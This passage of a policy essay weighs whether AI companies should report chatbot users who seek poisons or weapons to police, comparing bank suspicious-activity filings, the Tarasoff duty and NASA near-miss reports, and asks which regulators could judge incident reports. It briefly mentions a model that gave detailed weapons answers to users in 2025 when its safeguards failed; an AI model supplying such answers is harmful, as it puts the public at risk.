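OpenAI's stated threshold is a credible, real-world danger, and the company decides what is credible. The user who asked for a poison and then talked about killing their parents seems to meet almost any threshold, unless the rest of the conversation made clear that this was fiction or a joke. If OpenAI told no authority about any of these users, as the Journal reported, it either had a good reason not to report that user or set its threshold too high. CybersecAsia notes that it is unclear how many similar requests to other companies' chatbots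 came from people who meant harm and how many from people testing the system.

Reporting everyone who asks would swamp the police. Suppose 300 people ask a chatbot how to make a weapon or a poison, and three of them intend to hurt someone. If the company reports all 300, only one report in 100 concerns a dangerous person. At 20 hours per investigation, the police would spend 6,000 hours on the reports.

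Now suppose the company reports only people who also express a wish to hurt someone, and that this applies to two of the three dangerous users and six of the other 297. The police get eight reports, two of them well founded, and spend 160 hours on them. They miss the third dangerous user, who was careful enough to say nothing about wanting to hurt anyone. These numbers are made up, but a threshold based on stated intent will generally catch careless people and miss those who keep their plans to themselves, perhaps including the most capable ones.

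A false report can do far more damage than a false refusal. A novelist or toxicologist loses some time if a filter wrongly blocks them, but may face a police search, lose a job or have trouble at a border if a company wrongly reports them. Reporting would also deter other users. People ask chatbots about overdoses, poisonous plants and violent thoughts that frighten them, and some would stop asking if they thought the police might read the conversation. A parent whose child has swallowed something should not have to worry that asking about it will look suspicious.

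American law offers two models from other fields. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the government, usually without telling the customer, and they file millions of reports a year. They have an incentive to report too much, because regulators can punish them for failing to file a report but hardly ever for filing an unnecessary one. Psychotherapists have a much narrower duty, which began with the Tarasoff case. In 1969, a patient in California told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained the man and let him go, and he later killed her. The California Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens.

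The therapist's duty is the better starting point for chatbots because it depends on a serious threat of violence, not an alarming subject, but it would need some changes. A therapist knows the patient, while an AI company may have only an email address and a few messages. A threat to release a disease also has no single identifiable victim, so a company would need to act on threats to the public as well. A trained person should read the conversation before anyone calls the police, and the company should send them only what they need. The police also need to know what to do with a report for it to protect anyone, as the Tarasoff case shows.

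The users in the Journal's account lived around the world, so a law requiring companies to inform "the authorities" would have to specify which ones. American police can't visit a user in another country, and a company might reasonably hesitate to give a person's conversations to a government that jails its critics.

Regulators could learn a good deal without users' names. A company could report that a new model had given detailed weapons answers to a certain number of users, explain how its safeguards had failed and say when it expected to fix them. Pilots have sent NASA confidential reports of near misses since 1976, so airlines can learn from them without waiting for a crash. Under a similar rule, the government would have learned about GPT-5's answers in 2025 with almost no loss of privacy. The state laws don't require such reports, and the incident definition in Anthropic's framework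 wouldn't either, because it closely follows California's.

### Who would read the reports

Near-miss reports are useful only if someone in government can tell a dangerous answer from an alarming but useless one. Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, the financial regulator in New York, and the emergency management agency and attorney general in Illinois. These offices can enforce deadlines and respond to disasters, but they are unlikely to have virologists on staff who could make that judgment.

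The federal government has more of the right expertise, as the nuclear agency's work with Anthropic showed, but according to press reports in 2026, it has lost biosecurity staff. The administration is still acting on biosecurity. It issued the stricter DNA screening policy in November, and Gounder reports that a new agreement on biodefence and pandemic preparedness could move up to $2 billion from the National Institutes of Health to the Pentagon. But new rules and a larger defence budget won't quickly replace specialists who can recognise a missing step in a chatbot's answer.

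Anthropic acknowledges that mature independent evaluators don't yet exist, and would ideally like a government agency to do the evaluating. An agency would need its own experts, computers for testing models, and salaries competitive with those at the companies it oversees. Without these, it would have to ask the developer what the test results meant, and the developer would in practice still decide whether its own safeguards were good enough.
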